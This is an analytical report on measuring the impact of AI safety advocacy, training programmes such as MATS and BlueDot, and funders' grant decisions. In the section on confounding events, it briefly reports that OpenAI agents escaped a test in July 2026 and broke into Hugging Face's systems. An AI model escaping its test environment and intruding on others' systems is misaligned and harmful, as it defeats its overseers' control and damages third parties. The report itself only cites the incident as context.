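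On a five-point scale, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 and was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi were mainly testing the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the difference was just short of significance after correction and did not recur in the third experiment.

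A campaigner can cite these results as evidence that such headlines can cause a small change in belief, but they don't show how long the change lasts or whether anyone acts on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to measuring action. They asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last of six themes.

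Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their method can't establish that because it ranks messages against one another, so one theme must come last even if all six would move people to protest. The test also didn't require participants to sign anything, and it had no control group that saw no message. The two studies are compatible, since a message can shift beliefs and still be less appealing than one about jobs.

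A simpler design is to survey an audience before and after an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people at a Harvard book talk, whose median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The talk almost certainly caused the change in answers, since little else could have changed their minds in one evening. But people who already put the risk at 50 per cent and choose to attend a talk about it are unusual, and some may have given the answers they thought the speakers wanted. A second survey a month later would show how much of the change lasted, though other news could have affected the answers by then.

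### When events do the persuading

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attention to AI risk would have risen that summer even without any advocacy. Such an event is a *confounder*, something that changes the outcome at the same time as a campaign and makes their effects hard to separate.

Campaigners also began to use the event. In July and August, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to conservative and liberal focus groups, who registered their reactions on dials. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a message that begins with present problems such as jobs, moves on to the Hugging Face attack, and ends with catastrophe. If such a message persuades someone in September, both the campaign and the incident contributed, and there may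 be no meaningful way to divide the credit.

An evaluator can still estimate what the campaign added with a comparison group. Suppose support for a ban among lawmakers rises from 10 to 22 per cent in a country with a campaign, and from 4 to 11 per cent in a similar country without one. The campaign's estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 12 minus 7, or 5 percentage points. This assumes that without the campaign, the news would have raised support equally in both countries, which is doubtful if one of them has more AI companies or a more alarmed press.

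ControlAI could also compare British lawmakers it briefed shortly before the news of the attack with those it briefed shortly after. If staff had arranged the later meetings before the news broke, the two groups should be fairly similar. The size of any jump in the conversion rate would indicate how much the incident helped the briefing. To find out how much the briefings contributed to the September letter, ControlAI would instead need to compare lawmakers it had briefed by July with similar ones who had never met its staff.

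### Two winners in the midterms

The US elections of November 2026 produced clear results and exact spending figures, but also several incompatible claims of credit. Public First, a network funded partly by Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter regulation. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million in favour of lighter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won (59 per cent), compared with at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 (85 per cent). Public First's co-founder still celebrated "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation.

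The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) excludes those seats and finds that the side backed by the cryptocurrency and AI industries lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. The industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side. Competitive races are a better measure, but most of that money probably came from cryptocurrency companies. According to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, they spent $64 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who won. That could be about 86 per cent of the $74.7 million.

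The result also has ordinary explanations. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times adds that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both AI networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly by the general election. Their money had gone mainly into the earlier primaries, in which each party chooses its candidates, so a Democratic wave in November is poor evidence about either network's influence.

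The primaries are more informative, but the evidence from them is mixed. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. On election night, the result looked like a victory for the industry. Then OpenAI's employees protested, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, and the group's only named Democratic donor distanced himself from it. Public First's spending may have helped provoke this reaction, or the industry's spending against Bores may have been enough to provoke it.

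Winning candidates do not always support the policies their funders want, so counting wins can overstate a funder's success. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida after coming out in favour of the kind of state AI regulation that its donors oppose.

Politicians will act on what they think decided the election, whether or not they are right. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. According to Miller and colleagues, some Democrats treated their victory as a mandate to confront technology companies, and Representative Greg Casar called it an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". If enough of his colleagues agree, Congress may regulate AI because of an election that inflation and a war decided, and Public First and ControlAI could both plausibly claim credit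 for the law.

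## What do training programmes count, and what do the counts show?

A training programme's results should be easier to establish than a campaign's, because the programme has the name and CV of everyone it taught and can look them up years later, while campaigners cannot list the voters they persuaded. So far, programmes have learned a fair amount about what participants went on to do, but very little about what they would have done without the training.

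### From applications to careers

Training programmes can start by counting applicants. MATS had 429 for winter 2023–24 and accepted 15 per cent. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120, or 5 per cent, received offers. Rising demand is good news for the field, but it makes later results harder to interpret, because the more selective a programme becomes, the more likely its graduates would have succeeded without it.

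Training programmes also count attendance and completion. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 67 per cent of participants in a BlueDot Impact course were still attending by the eighth session. Half completed a project, up from 36 per cent on the March course, and 56 per cent of the submitted projects earned a high rating, up from 42 per cent. The project figures imply that the share of participants who produced a highly rated project rose from about 15 to 28 per cent. Staff can use such numbers to improve a course within months, without waiting to see whether participants change career.

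Almost every programme also asks whether participants liked it. MATS fellows gave the winter 2023–24 programme 9.2 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend it. A later cohort gave an average rating of 9.4 and a median of 10, according to MATS. Once the typical participant gives full marks, the score can hardly show an improvement, and it may not show a decline either. Leaf, a British programme that helps talented teenagers explore how to do good, put far less effort into the curriculum of its online AI course than into those of its other courses. Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* reports that participants were still very likely to recommend all of the courses, with an average score of 9.0.

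Mentors' opinions are more informative because mentors have seen the work. After the winter programme, they assessed 56 MATS fellows and thought that within a year 77 per cent could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41 per cent could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16 per cent could found a new safety research organisation. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* lists 51 people whose last cohort was that winter's. About two years later, 33 of them (65 per cent) had published at least one paper of any kind. The mentors were judging what fellows could do, not predicting what they would do, and the 51 exclude people who returned for a later cohort. Even so, some fellows evidently did not do what their mentors thought they could.

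In an advertisement for its summer 2026 programme, MATS reports that it has trained 446 fellows over four years, and that they have co-written more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations. It says that about 80 per cent of alumni now work directly on AI safety or security, and that around 10 per cent have co-founded a start-up in the field. MATS does not explain in the advertisement how it arrived at the 80 per cent.

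### The alumni who did not reply

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni and received 123 replies, most of them from recent cohorts. An unsigned analysis covers the 106 people whose latest cohort was the fourth or later. Its figures for each cohort, added together, show that about 64 per cent had published since MATS and about 46 per cent had received funding. Both percentages could be slightly too low, because the analysis counts blank answers, such as those about funding, as "no".

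The survey doesn't provide a reliable employment rate, even for the people who answered it. Its figures imply that about 95 per cent of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation and about 81 per cent at a company developing frontier AI, so many people would have to be in both categories. The written summary of the same data gives a lower range for safety organisations, 50 to 80 per cent or more, depending on the cohort.

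Non-response adds much more uncertainty. Suppose that 80 per cent of the 123 respondents, or 98 people, worked on AI safety. MATS published its total of 446 fellows before the next cohort had finished, so the total probably covers the same cohorts as the survey, which would leave 323 people who did not reply. The true share was 22 per cent (98 out of 446) if none of them worked in the field, and 94 per cent (421 out of 446) if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but if half of them worked in the field, the share for everyone would be 58 per cent rather than 80.

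MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply to its survey, and suggests treating the results as an upper bound. This is a sensible assumption, since alumni who have left the field have little reason to fill in the form, but those who did not reply may also include founders who were too busy.

For publications, MATS can check whether survey respondents are typical of all fellows, because it can find papers without asking anyone. Among respondents from the fifth to the seventh cohorts, 78 per cent reported a publication. MATS's own list, which covers 199 fellows from those cohorts, shows a publication for 73 per cent. The list is more recent than the survey, so some fellows had extra months to publish, and the gap may have been wider at the time of the survey. Still, respondents do not seem to have been very unusual in this respect. They could be less typical in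 the jobs they took, since someone can publish the paper they began at MATS and then take a job outside AI safety.

MATS could check jobs in the same way. If its staff looked up 50 randomly chosen non-respondents and found 30 working in the field, the estimate for all alumni would be about 65 per cent, with a margin of error of about 10 points. A few days of searching would narrow the range of possible answers from 72 points to about 20.

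### What the fellows would have done instead

Even a complete count of alumni working in the field would include people who would have entered it without the programme. At the start of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked fellows what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS didn't exist. About 24 per cent said they would be doing alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend) without a mentor, and another 13 per cent said they would be doing it with one. A further 21 per cent said they would be working at a technology company on something else, and 13 per cent said they would be taking classes.

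Up to 37 per cent of the fellows would have spent the winter on the same subject even without MATS. The programme may have made them better researchers, but it did not add them to the field that winter. Fellows answered before they knew how the programme would turn out, so hindsight could not have influenced their answers. But the question covers only one winter. A fellow who would have taken a software job might have moved into safety a year later, and one who would have worked alone might have given up by spring.

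MATS's effect also depends on what its mentors would otherwise have done. Of the mentors who replied, 74 per cent said mentoring took time away from projects they were already pursuing, and 95 per cent said that one more fellow would have slowed their own work. MATS counts the papers its fellows write, but there is no way to count the papers mentors would have written in that time. Some mentors said they would otherwise have mentored for a different programme, in which case MATS moved some opportunities from other programmes rather than creating new ones.

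When the 2025 survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them, the most common answer was improved research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The analysis nevertheless concludes that connections and CVs "dominate the list". That is defensible only if one adds the last three answers together, for 75 mentions, some of which may come from the same person. The distinction matters because a stronger CV may only decide which of two equally good candidates gets a job, without adding to the field as a better researcher does.

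Founders' accounts are the most striking evidence of this kind. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, says in the MATS advertisement that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He is better placed than anyone else to judge, although he is now a MATS mentor. But his statement is only about Apollo, and given his earlier preparation and the grant he already had, he might well have worked on deceptive AI somewhere else.

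### BlueDot's class of 2022

BlueDot Impact looked everyone up to avoid missing alumni who don't answer surveys. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* follows the 342 people, out of 450 applicants, to whom it offered a place that year. Staff judged from the application forms that 18 of them had been working on AI safety before the course. They then searched LinkedIn pages, personal websites and blog posts, and sent out a survey in January 2024. They concluded that 123 now worked on AI safety roughly full-time. That is 36 per cent of the 342, although BlueDot gives 37.

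The total had therefore risen by 105. BlueDot divided these people by what they had written in their applications. Eighty-five already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there, and BlueDot claims only to have helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had different plans or none, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course.

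Counting only these 20 is more careful than claiming all 105 additional people in the field. The course cost roughly £150,000, at about £440 per student, which is about £1,400 for each of the 105 or £7,500 for each of the 20.

Both figures depend on guesses about what people would have done without the course. Some of the 85 might have given up, which would make 20 too low. But ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and jobs in AI safety multiplied over the following years, so some of the 20 might have changed their plans anyway. BlueDot admits that in 2022 it did not know who was doing the reading or, in many cases, who was turning up, so the 123 would include anyone who accepted a place, skipped the sessions and later joined an AI safety team.

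BlueDot could have learned more from the 108 applicants who did not receive an offer. It had their CVs and career plans and could have searched for them online in the same way, but it reports no such search. They were presumably weaker candidates on average, so it would prove little if few of them had found work in AI safety. But if 30 per cent of them had also found such work, it would be hard to believe the course had made much difference.

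The 36 per cent also cannot be applied to BlueDot Impact's later courses. Its *Technical AI Safety* reports that more than 10,000 people have been trained since 2022 and that "100s" now work on making AI go well. Even if "100s" meant 999, the rate would be under 10 per cent. A lower rate does not necessarily mean that the teaching got worse, because many of these people took their course recently and some courses may be much less demanding.

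### Six answers about one camp

In January 2024 the research firm Arb published an assessment of AI Safety Camp that the camp's organisers had commissioned. Both of Arb's directors had attended the camp, so they gave the main work to a colleague, Sam Holton. They and the organisers could still comment on his draft. Holton and his co-author, Yagudin, judged that a short camp for newcomers does most of its good by producing researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. They used a survey, which only 24 of 249 past participants answered, and separately looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps.

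Their results show how much the answer depends on the question.

| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Survey respondents who work on AI safety or have a side project in it | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| Tracked participants with a publication on AI or AI safety | 48 of 101 (48%) |
| Tracked participants who first published on it after the camp | 21 of 101 (21%) |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 (17%) |
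| Tracked participants whose careers the camp plausibly redirected | 8 of 101 (8%) |
| Respondents who called it pivotal, as a share of all participants | 4 of 249 (1.6%) |

The first and last figures are both accurate, although an organiser raising funds could choose the first and a critic the last. The last figure counts everyone who did not reply as unchanged by the camp. Holton and Yagudin prefer the 8 per cent figure. To calculate it, they started with the 21 people who had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published something afterwards, apart from their camp project. They then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related subject, because such people might well have moved into safety anyway.

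From this, Holton and Yagudin estimated that future camps would convert 5 to 10 per cent of participants, and gave that range a 70 per cent chance of being right. Chance alone would produce an uncertainty about that wide in a sample of 101, so the range leaves almost no room for mistakes about the eight people. Participants are already interested in AI safety when they apply, as Holton and Yagudin acknowledge, and some of the eight might have started publishing without the camp. But the method also misses anyone who went into policy or operations and never published.

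At this conversion rate, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000, depending on the camp's budget. Holton and Yagudin compare this with an average of $53,000 a year for grants that let people train themselves. They found no comparable estimate for MATS. They also could not assess how good the new researchers' work was, which any estimate of the cost of a year of useful research would require.

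Holton expected to find almost nobody whose career the camp had changed, and the number of clear examples surprised him. This is modest evidence in the camp's favour because he reported a result that contradicted his expectation, though it also suited his client.

### Asking people who are already in the field

Coefficient Giving asked people in the field how they got there, rather than asking what became of a programme's participants. Asya Bergal describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on AI and other catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents listed the four most important influences on their career, without a list of options. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding.

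Respondents named university groups most often (25 per cent), followed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (20 per cent), the conferences of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good (12 per cent), and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing (11 per cent). Only 2 per cent named MATS, the same share as an online AI safety course. MATS was young in 2023 and many respondents had chosen their careers before it existed, so its low score is not evidence of how well the later programme works.

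Making the question open-ended was a good decision, because people would have been more likely to tick the funder's own grantees if the survey had listed them. The survey is fairly strong evidence that organised programmes, along with friends, books and luck, matter to the people who end up in this work. It cannot show how often a programme succeeds. If a university group attracted 1,000 students and five of them entered the field, all five might name it as an influence, but the other 995 would never receive the survey.

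Surveying similar people who went elsewhere, such as machine-learning graduates who now work in finance, would help. If a quarter of them had also belonged to one of these university groups, membership would not distinguish them from the people who entered the field. If almost none had, the groups would look more important, though students already worried about AI would still have been the most likely to join.

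The life histories that Bergal collected carry the same risk of double counting as the briefings and letters in the invented example. One of MATS's two leaders had co-organised a university effective altruism group, taken the first round of a course whose second round BlueDot later followed up, and joined MATS's pilot programme. He then attended a workshop where he met many of his future colleagues. The organisers of each of these four activities could count him as a success.

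### The missing comparison group

All these evaluations lack a comparison group of similar people who did not get the training. Comparing participants with all applicants would not be enough, because programmes choose the people who look most likely to succeed. MATS could partly predict which fellows would later publish, using only their applications and reviewers' scores. Given one fellow who had published and one who hadn't, its statistical models picked the one who had published about three times in four, though they would probably do worse on new fellows. If information from before the programme predicts later papers, some of those papers are a result of selection rather than training.

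A lottery among borderline applicants would help a programme estimate how many of them would have entered the field without it. Suppose a programme admits its strongest applicants as usual, then has 40 places left and 80 borderline candidates whom it cannot confidently rank. It draws 40 names at random. Two years later, 24 of the 40 admitted by lottery and 16 of the 40 rejected work in AI safety. The programme would normally have reported a 60 per cent success rate for the admitted group. The lottery shows that 40 per cent would have entered the field anyway, so the programme added about 8 people rather than 24.

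With groups of 40, the margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 21 points, too large for much confidence in the result. Combining four years of lotteries would reduce the margin to about 11 points. The result would still apply only to borderline candidates, so it could not show what MATS does for its best fellows. It also could not show how often MATS produces an organisation like Apollo, because such successes are so rare that one more or fewer in either group could easily be luck.

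Competition for jobs is a harder problem. If safety organisations have a fixed number of vacancies, a winner may take a job that a loser would otherwise have got. The lottery would then show a benefit to the winners even if the field gained no one. The losers will also look for help elsewhere or try again. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. If a loser gets in later, an evaluator should still count them in the losing group, because removing them would leave that group without its most persistent members.

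Programmes that don't want to select applicants by lottery can compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance*, a Dutch study, applies this method to young researchers who wanted to work abroad. A committee ranked their proposals, and the funder paid for the best. The study compares applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one on whether they left academia, how much they published, how often others cited them and how many co-authors they had. The comparison is fair if a place or two in the ranking reflects little more than chance.

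MATS (2026) examined how well application data predicted mentors' later ratings of their fellows. Across three cohorts, the data explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in ratings. Applicants with high scores on a programming test were much more likely to be admitted, but among those admitted, the score had almost no relation to the mentor's rating. The results cover only people MATS admitted, so the test may still identify unsuitable applicants. But the results do suggest that choosing between two good applicants is close to guesswork.

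Student groups have had mixed results using application scores to predict later engagement. At Yale EA, scores did not predict engagement in the introductory programme (*Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*). At LSE EA, they moderately predicted engagement, although higher marks for writing were associated with less engagement (*LSE EA's fellowship application scores moderately predicted*).

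MATS could estimate the effect of its training by using mentors' rankings to compare the later careers of the last people to receive an offer and the first on the waiting list, which had about 63 names. Comparing applicants just above and below the 2026 cut-off, a combined score that determined which 600 or so applicants mentors would consider, would not measure this effect because hardly anyone on either side received the training. Mentors almost never chose people who had barely passed, and none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the normal way appeared on any mentor's ranked list. MATS already has the applications and rankings, but the data it lists for its analysis do not include the later careers of the people it turned down.

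A lottery among borderline candidates would not affect anyone MATS could already recognise as exceptional. This matters because MATS believes a few exceptional people will account for most of its impact, so it might object to losing one by chance. MATS also described the applicants it narrowly rejected in 2023–24 as "generally quite talented", so the average loss from choosing at random among them should be small.

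No AI safety training programme appears to have published the results of such a lottery. The closest to a cut-off comparison is from Leaf, which had 755 applicants for a residential programme in 2023. Leaf and Michael Noetel compared accepted applicants with narrowly rejected ones three months after the programme, adjusting for the remaining differences. Leaf found some positive changes, but fewer than it had hoped given the cost, and called the results disappointing. Its managing director lowered his estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness to about a third of the previous year's and put residential programmes aside indefinitely.

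Leaf's result is a poor guide to what MATS or BlueDot achieves, because Leaf teaches teenagers and three months is too short to observe a career. Still, this small organisation made a comparison that much richer programmes have not reported. It then expanded its online courses, which cost about £40 per participant who finished. Most of its leading online participants said their career plans had changed, but Leaf reports no comparison with rejected applicants for these courses.

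## Can different kinds of work be compared, and how do funders choose?

A donor with $200,000 could pay for a training programme or for more briefings by the invented group that won 40 signatures. The programme reports careers and the group reports signatures, so the donor cannot tell from these figures alone which would reduce the risk more. To compare them, the donor needs a common unit or has to trust somebody's judgement.

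### A year of research as the unit

Analysts working for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) made an early attempt at a common unit, the *quality-adjusted research year* (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work, 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at their most productive. The definition also requires that the work be done now, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which studies how to make AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

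CAIS compares research with an hour of a scientist's work on adversarial robustness. It counts a professor's hour as ten scientist hours, and an engineer's or doctoral student's hour as a tenth of a scientist hour. CAIS thinks research on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model) is ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, so it gives that research a relevance weight of 10. Research with little bearing on safety gets a weight of zero.

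For one participant, the formula is:

QARYs = type of researcher × ability × the sum, over 60 years, of (time spent on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

The analysts estimate the value of each participant's expected career with and without the programme. They subtract the second figure from the first, add up the differences for all participants, and divide the total by the programme's cost. This credits the programme only with its counterfactual effect, which alumni surveys usually cannot isolate. But the analysts have to guess what each participant would have done without the programme.

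The time discount reduces the value of research by 20 per cent for each year it is delayed. A research year that starts eight years from now, about when a current undergraduate might finish a doctorate, counts as 0.8 to the power of 8, or 0.17 of a research year today. The analysts defend this by pointing out that new research subjects often grow exponentially, so one extra person matters much more among three researchers than among 300. Others think the most useful safety research will need more advanced models than exist yet. Someone who believed research became 20 per cent more valuable each year would count the same future year as 4.3 research years today. The two estimates of the value of training the undergraduate would differ by a factor of about 25, even if all other assumptions were the same.

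A simplified example, with every weight set to 1 and no discount, shows how much the answer depends on the guesses. Suppose a $200,000 programme for 100 people raises each person's chance of a ten-year research career from 3 to 5 per cent. It adds two careers, or 20 research years, at $10,000 per year. If 4.5 per cent would have had such careers without the programme, it adds only five research years, at $40,000 per year. If the rise really is two percentage points but only three years of each career come in time to matter, it adds six research years, at about $33,000 per year. If both problems apply, it adds one and a half research years, at about $133,000 per year. Five participants become researchers in all four cases, so counting them later would not show which case is the real one.

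The discount has a similar effect. At 20 per cent a year, a ten-year career that begins at once is worth about four present-day research years, and one that begins after eight years of study is worth about 0.7. The two extra careers would therefore cost $25,000 per research year if they began at once and about $150,000 if they began after eight years of study.

### What the models found

The analysts applied the full formula to four programmes for students and three for professionals. The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day programme for selected secondary-school students, and MLSS was a summer course that CAIS has since discontinued. The professional programmes all took place at a leading machine-learning conference. For comparison, the analysts estimated the effect of paying an unusually able scientist for one year, or a doctoral student for five, to study trojans instead of something irrelevant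 to safety. The last column below shows the cost divided by the extra QARYs.

| Programme | Cost | Extra QARYs | Cost per QARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | $209,000 |
| MLSS course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | $52,000 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | $7,000 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | $2,900 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | $2,500 |
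| Safety workshop | $110,000 | 360 | $310 |
| Safety social event | $5,200 | 150 | $35 |
| Paying a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | $6,000 |
| Paying a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | $29,000 |

On these figures, the social event was about 6,000 times as cost-effective as Atlas. The analysts did not conclude that CAIS should spend all its money on social events, because a conference has a limited number of researchers to invite. They also warned that the Atlas estimate was especially weak. Atlas's organisers were too busy to check the numbers, and Atlas had aims besides safety research. The analysts leaned towards optimism to try to compensate.

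The result for the social event deserves more suspicion than the analysts gave it. A reader who went through the code found that the event was supposed to raise the relevance of the average guest's research from about 0.21 to 0.26. This came to roughly half a QARY per guest, which the reader found surprising for a party. The analysts counted as a guest roughly anyone who stayed longer than five minutes. If the true effect were a hundredth of their estimate, each QARY would cost about $3,500, and the event would be no better than the undergraduate stipends.

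### Where the numbers came from

Relevance influences the results most but has the weakest evidence. The analysts asked people who ran the programmes what participants had been working on and how that might have changed, then adjusted the answers for consistency. They admitted that this was not a robust method for such an important input, and recommended comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group.

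They also estimated that two plausible views about which research matters could change a programme's result more than a thousandfold. For example, one hypothetical programme copied the trojan prize but offered $15,000 less in awards and switched the subject to power aversion, roughly how to stop AI systems from seeking power. CAIS gives that subject a relevance of 100. The estimated benefit rose from 26 QARYs to 490, almost entirely because of the relevance score, which reflects CAIS's opinion. A funder with a different opinion could rank the same programmes differently.

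Readers had trouble finding some of the assumptions. One could not see how paying one scientist for one year could produce 84 QARYs. The analysts explained that they had assumed the scientist was ten times as able as average and would work on a subject ten times as relevant, which gives 100 before discounting. Another reader then looked for the tenfold ability in the published code and found that every ability setting was one. A third asked which inputs came from evidence that programmes had gathered and which from CAIS's own views, and whether CAIS still used the models to choose what to run.

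The analysts had called the work a starting point for discussion and said that most of the assumptions came from "a short moment of thought". They defended modelling by arguing that it makes people state what they disagree about, and they invited critics to build rival models. They also tested how the student results changed under different wages, fixed costs, job prospects and weights for types of researcher. Only one change, to the weights for the student group, changed a result by a factor of three or more.

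This is a reasonable defence of comparing two similar student programmes, since an error in the discount or in the value of a professor will affect both in much the same way. It doesn't cover relevance, which the test left out, or comparisons between students and professionals, who start their research at different times. But the reader who questioned the social event could do so only because the analysts had published their code. Critics could not have checked a grantmaker's hunch that the event was worthwhile.

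### Where advocacy fits

QARYs assign no value to the work of a politician or lobbyist. The analysts acknowledged this and suggested that a funder could set a fixed exchange rate between research years and other goods, or convert everything into reductions in the probability of catastrophe.

The invented group's briefings cost $4,000 for each extra signature. If a research year costs $10,000, the briefings are the better choice when one signature is worth more than 0.4 of a research year. If the training programme's true effect is only half a percentage point, a research year costs $40,000 and the threshold falls to 0.1. The donor therefore has to decide how much research a signature is worth, but there is almost no evidence for setting that exchange rate. Someone who thinks research is useless without a ban would choose a very different rate from someone who thinks a ban is impossible.

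A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, proposed a unit for comparing both kinds of work. A *micro-doom* is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, so a project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 of them. Funders could then compare micro-dooms averted per dollar. He later gave up on the idea because he concluded that correct estimates were so difficult that grantmakers mostly had to make their best qualitative guess. He thought most grantmakers would agree.

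### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

GiveWell recommends charities, mostly in global health, and publishes detailed estimates of how much good each one does per dollar. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (September 2025), Trazzi asked for similar estimates for AI safety, such as how much $10 million for a given organisation would reduce the risk of extinction by 2035. The people who replied, several of whom advise donors or make grants, agreed that nothing of the kind existed.

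Michael Dickens answered that nobody could produce such a figure with anything like GiveWell's rigour. An analyst could make up the uncertain inputs, but readers would dispute them, and changing them would radically change the result. He still thought people should make more rough estimates. He knew of only one such effort, a set of models Nuño Sempere built in 2021.

Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and had once worked at GiveWell, pointed out that estimates in this field go out of date quickly. An organisation with close ties to one political party may lose most of its value after an election, and a research method can go out of fashion within a few years. GiveWell can rely on studies that take much longer, including one she believed took eight years from start to publication. She also thought there were fewer small and medium-sized donors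 who would change their giving in response to such estimates. Comparing AI charities with GiveWell's would also raise philosophical problems, such as how much weight to give people who do not exist yet.

Austin, who works at Manifund, added some reasons unrelated to measurement. People in AI safety know one another, so they share opinions about organisations by word of mouth, and publishing a harsh review of a colleague takes a thick skin. Large funders have little to gain from publishing their analyses, because they will have money to give away in any case, and publishing would expose them to criticism.

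These social reasons matter because more data would not remove them. A field that could not measure its effect on the risk could still publish budgets, outputs, failed targets and the opinions of named reviewers. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Neel Nanda suggested stating a set of assumptions about AI, then estimating what an extra million dollars would achieve if they were true. This modest analysis would also be possible now. A donor who expects superintelligence within five years and one who expects it in thirty could each use the estimates that fit their view.

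Few people have tried to compare different kinds of work. *GiveWell for AI safety* describes an attempt that took about 20 hours and asks whether Manifund could publish rigorous evaluations. By April 2026 Manifund had published only its comparison of video-makers, and Austin said it had no others in preparation.

Donors can read the reasoning that some individuals publish. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) gives one donor's case for funding AI policy work, following shallow reviews of relevant organisations the year before. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) reports on organisations he came across while advising the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Readers can disagree with particular judgements in such reviews, but each review depends on how much one person could find out.

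### How the large funders say they decide

Coefficient Giving publishes six main considerations for its grants in AI governance: whether the theory of change justifies the work, the applicant's record on similar projects, their strategic judgement, their awareness of risks, the cost-effectiveness of the budget, and whether the amount requested suits the fund. It says it weighs these "holistically", so an applicant cannot tell how much strong judgement would make up for a weak record. It is also willing to back projects that will probably fail, which makes its decisions even harder to predict.

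Longview Philanthropy advises donors who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. One of its advisers told Trazzi that it estimates cost-effectiveness, though differently from GiveWell, and looks for the best use of the next donation across technical research, field-building and policy. When Longview recommends a grant, it gives the donor numerical predictions of the main outcomes. Those predictions could be valuable evidence about its judgement if it published them with the results.

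The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, has several people it calls recommenders each assess the applications, then combines their views with those of its donors. It also gives applicants anonymous feedback and lets them ask one round of questions. Using several recommenders reduces the influence of one person's blind spots, but only if they form their opinions separately. One recommender, who described themselves as "not a DC insider", told a rejected applicant in Washington that they had mainly deferred to people who were.

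At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers may add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average meets a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 for years and later rose to 2.9. The score reflects how much the managers like a project, but there is no published scheme for assigning points.

Because the threshold rose, a rejection is only weak evidence about an organisation's quality. Zvi struggled to find worthy applications when he first advised SFF in 2021. He found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025, many from organisations whose budgets had outgrown what the fund could support. A group whose work was equally good throughout could have won a grant in 2021 and been rejected in 2025.

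Grantmakers are also scarce, so money is not always what limits funding. According to the recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years. If that is right, some good organisations will go without funding because nobody had time to evaluate them.

### The end of the Center for AI Policy

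The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a Washington advocacy group that wanted Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023. It drafted a model law under which private auditors would examine the most advanced AI systems and a government office could block their release. In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed to the public for money. CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month. By June it had stopped operating.

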